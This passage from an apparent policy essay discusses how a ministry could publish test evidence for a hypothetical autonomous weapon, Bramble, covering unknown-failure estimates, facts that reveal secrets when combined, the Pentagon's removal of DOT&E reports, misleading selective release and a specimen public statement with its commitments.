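*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which deals with American military AI, organises the evidence for a system under explicit claims. The evidence ranges from the origin of the training data to the results of security tests. A ministry with such a file could publish a claim, such as "the training images include people surrendering", and keep the images secret. But outsiders could use a list of what the data include to guess what they lack. The ministry could avoid this by using the same list for every weapon, limited to the situations that the law requires all of them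 to handle.

A list of known weaknesses contains only what the testers found. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses undiscovered weaknesses by limiting the chance that the next trial will reveal a new kind of failure. The method builds on a 1953 estimator of that chance, which divides the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of trials. If Bramble's 10 failures in 1,000 trials were of five kinds, and three of those kinds had appeared only once, the estimate would be 3 in 1,000.

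Testers who check an ordinary 95 per cent limit after every trial, and stop when it looks good, will be wrong more than 5 per cent of the time. The limit that Li and colleagues calculate stays valid however often the testers look. A ministry could publish it without naming any flaws, so it would reveal little of military value.

The calculation would also be easy to abuse. The ministry decides what counts as a new kind of failure, so it could hide new kinds by labelling every failure "misidentification". The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, or that the testers know how the two differ. Li and colleagues tried their method on records of software-writing agents, whose users don't usually try to make them fail, whereas Bramble's enemies will look for situations that the testers missed.

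### When harmless facts add up

Several harmless facts can reveal a secret when someone combines them. Suppose the army's annual report says that Bramble made 10 errors in 1,000 trials. A year later, the maker reports in a brochure that only 1 of those errors occurred in the 900 clear-weather trials. A reader can work out that the other 9 errors occurred in the remaining 100 trials, and a public contract for fog machines at the test range shows that those trials took place in fog. The three offices that published these facts have together disclosed Bramble's error rate in fog without knowing it.

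Real documents contain similar clues. DOT&E's 2026 report mentions that a test centre can imitate an adversary's use of lasers against the sensors of an autonomous Army transport vehicle. The report does not disclose whether the lasers worked, but a reader learns what kind of sensor the vehicle carries and what the testers think might defeat it.

In July 2026 the Pentagon told Responsible Statecraft that it had taken 25 years of the test office's annual reports off public view because adversaries could use AI to "compile disparate, unclassified data points" into profiles of American weaknesses (*Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*). The concern is reasonable, because comparing 25 reports with every brochure and contract notice used to take analysts a long time, and language models can now do much of it quickly.

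Removing the reports was still a poor answer, because an enemy that wanted the old ones has surely had copies for years. The removal mainly inconvenienced the office's domestic readers. POGO found that the office had taken down the links but not the files, so in mid-August anyone with the right address could still open many of them. POGO has since gathered the reports on its own site. It also points out that federal law requires an unclassified annual report to be published online. Two members of Congress demanded an explanation, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

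The office had tried something milder before, moving performance data on more than 20 weapons programmes from the public edition of its 2021 report to a restricted edition for Congress and the department (Breaking Defense, 2022). The restricted section on the F-35, which journalists saw, contained little that would surprise close followers of the aircraft, according to *Pentagon restricted known info about F-35 in controversial 'controlled' tester report* (Breaking Defense, 2022). The office returned to a single edition the next year, after criticism from Congress (Breaking Defense, 2023).

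Tom Christie, who ran the office from 2001 to 2005, explained the thinking behind an earlier restriction in the Center for Public Integrity's *Pentagon weapons test report harder to get since 9/11*: "why advertise that our weapons don't work". He still favoured putting the reports back online, with a classified version for anything too sensitive to publish.

The ministry that owns Bramble could keep a register of everything that it and the maker have released about the vehicle. Before each new release, someone would try to work out the vehicle's secrets from the register and the new material together, using the AI tools an enemy would use. That person would have stopped the brochure. A ministry that has published a total should never publish all but one of its parts, because anyone could then calculate the missing part by subtraction.

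### True statements that mislead

A ministry can also mislead outsiders without writing anything false. If it left the runs in rain out of Bramble's original results, a reader would calculate an error rate of 0.2 per cent instead of the 3 per cent found over all 1,560 runs. A ceiling for the permitted conditions also excludes rain, but the ministry says that the ceiling covers only those conditions.

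Vague assurances can be just as misleading. For years Britain said it had "carefully weighed" the military value of its cluster munitions against the risk to civilians. The campaign group Article 36 calls this a sham, because the government turned out to have made no effort to find out what the risk was. A form requiring the government to state how many tests it had run would have exposed this failure much sooner.

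DOT&E was more careful about an electronic-warfare system for the F-15. In its public summary of a classified report, it called the system effective "in the environment in which it was tested" and admitted that test-range limits had kept testers from fully exploring the system's performance, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15 EW Suite Declared 'Effective'*. Readers therefore knew the verdict had limits, though they could not tell how narrow the test environment was.

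The best protection against selective release is a standard form that the ministry fixes before the trials and uses for every weapon. If the ministry withholds an item, it leaves the heading in place and gives the reason. A cryptographic commitment to the test plan would also stop the ministry from quietly dropping a trial that went badly.

### A specimen statement for Bramble

Read from top to bottom, the left-hand column is a statement that the ministry could publish about Bramble, based on its original trials.

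| Public statement | What the sentence commits the state to |
|---|---|
| On 3 March, before any unit received Bramble, a military lawyer completed the legal review of software version 2. | A dated file must exist. The statement does not cover version 3, so the army needs a new one before it installs that update. |
| The lawyer could order tests and refuse approval. | Parliament can look for both powers in the regulations and ask when a lawyer last used them. |
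| The lawyer found Bramble's use lawful under conditions, which soldiers receive as orders. | The state cannot later claim that Bramble is lawful everywhere. An investigator can ask to see the orders. |
| An operator must watch and be able to stop the gun. | Any unsupervised attack breaks a public promise. |
| We ran 1,560 field trials with role-players dressed as civilians. | Simulated trials do not count towards this number, and a cleared reviewer can check it against the records. |
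| Where Bramble may fire, we are 95 per cent confident that it marks fewer than 1 in 100 such people as targets under the tested conditions. | The ministry needs enough trials for every permitted condition. It gives no total of errors, so nobody can find the rain figure by subtraction. |
| Version 1 missed some surrenders, so the developer retrained it and we repeated the trials. | The state admits a flaw that it has repaired. No vehicle may still be running version 1. |
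| We withhold the other conditions and detailed results because an enemy could exploit them. | Embarrassment, legal privilege and the maker's commercial interests are not grounds for withholding them. |
| A reviewer appointed by parliament has read the full file and may publish any disagreement. | The ministry cannot show the reviewer only part of the file or veto criticism. |
| We will publish the results within five years unless that reviewer agrees to a delay. | The ministry cannot postpone publication on its own authority. |
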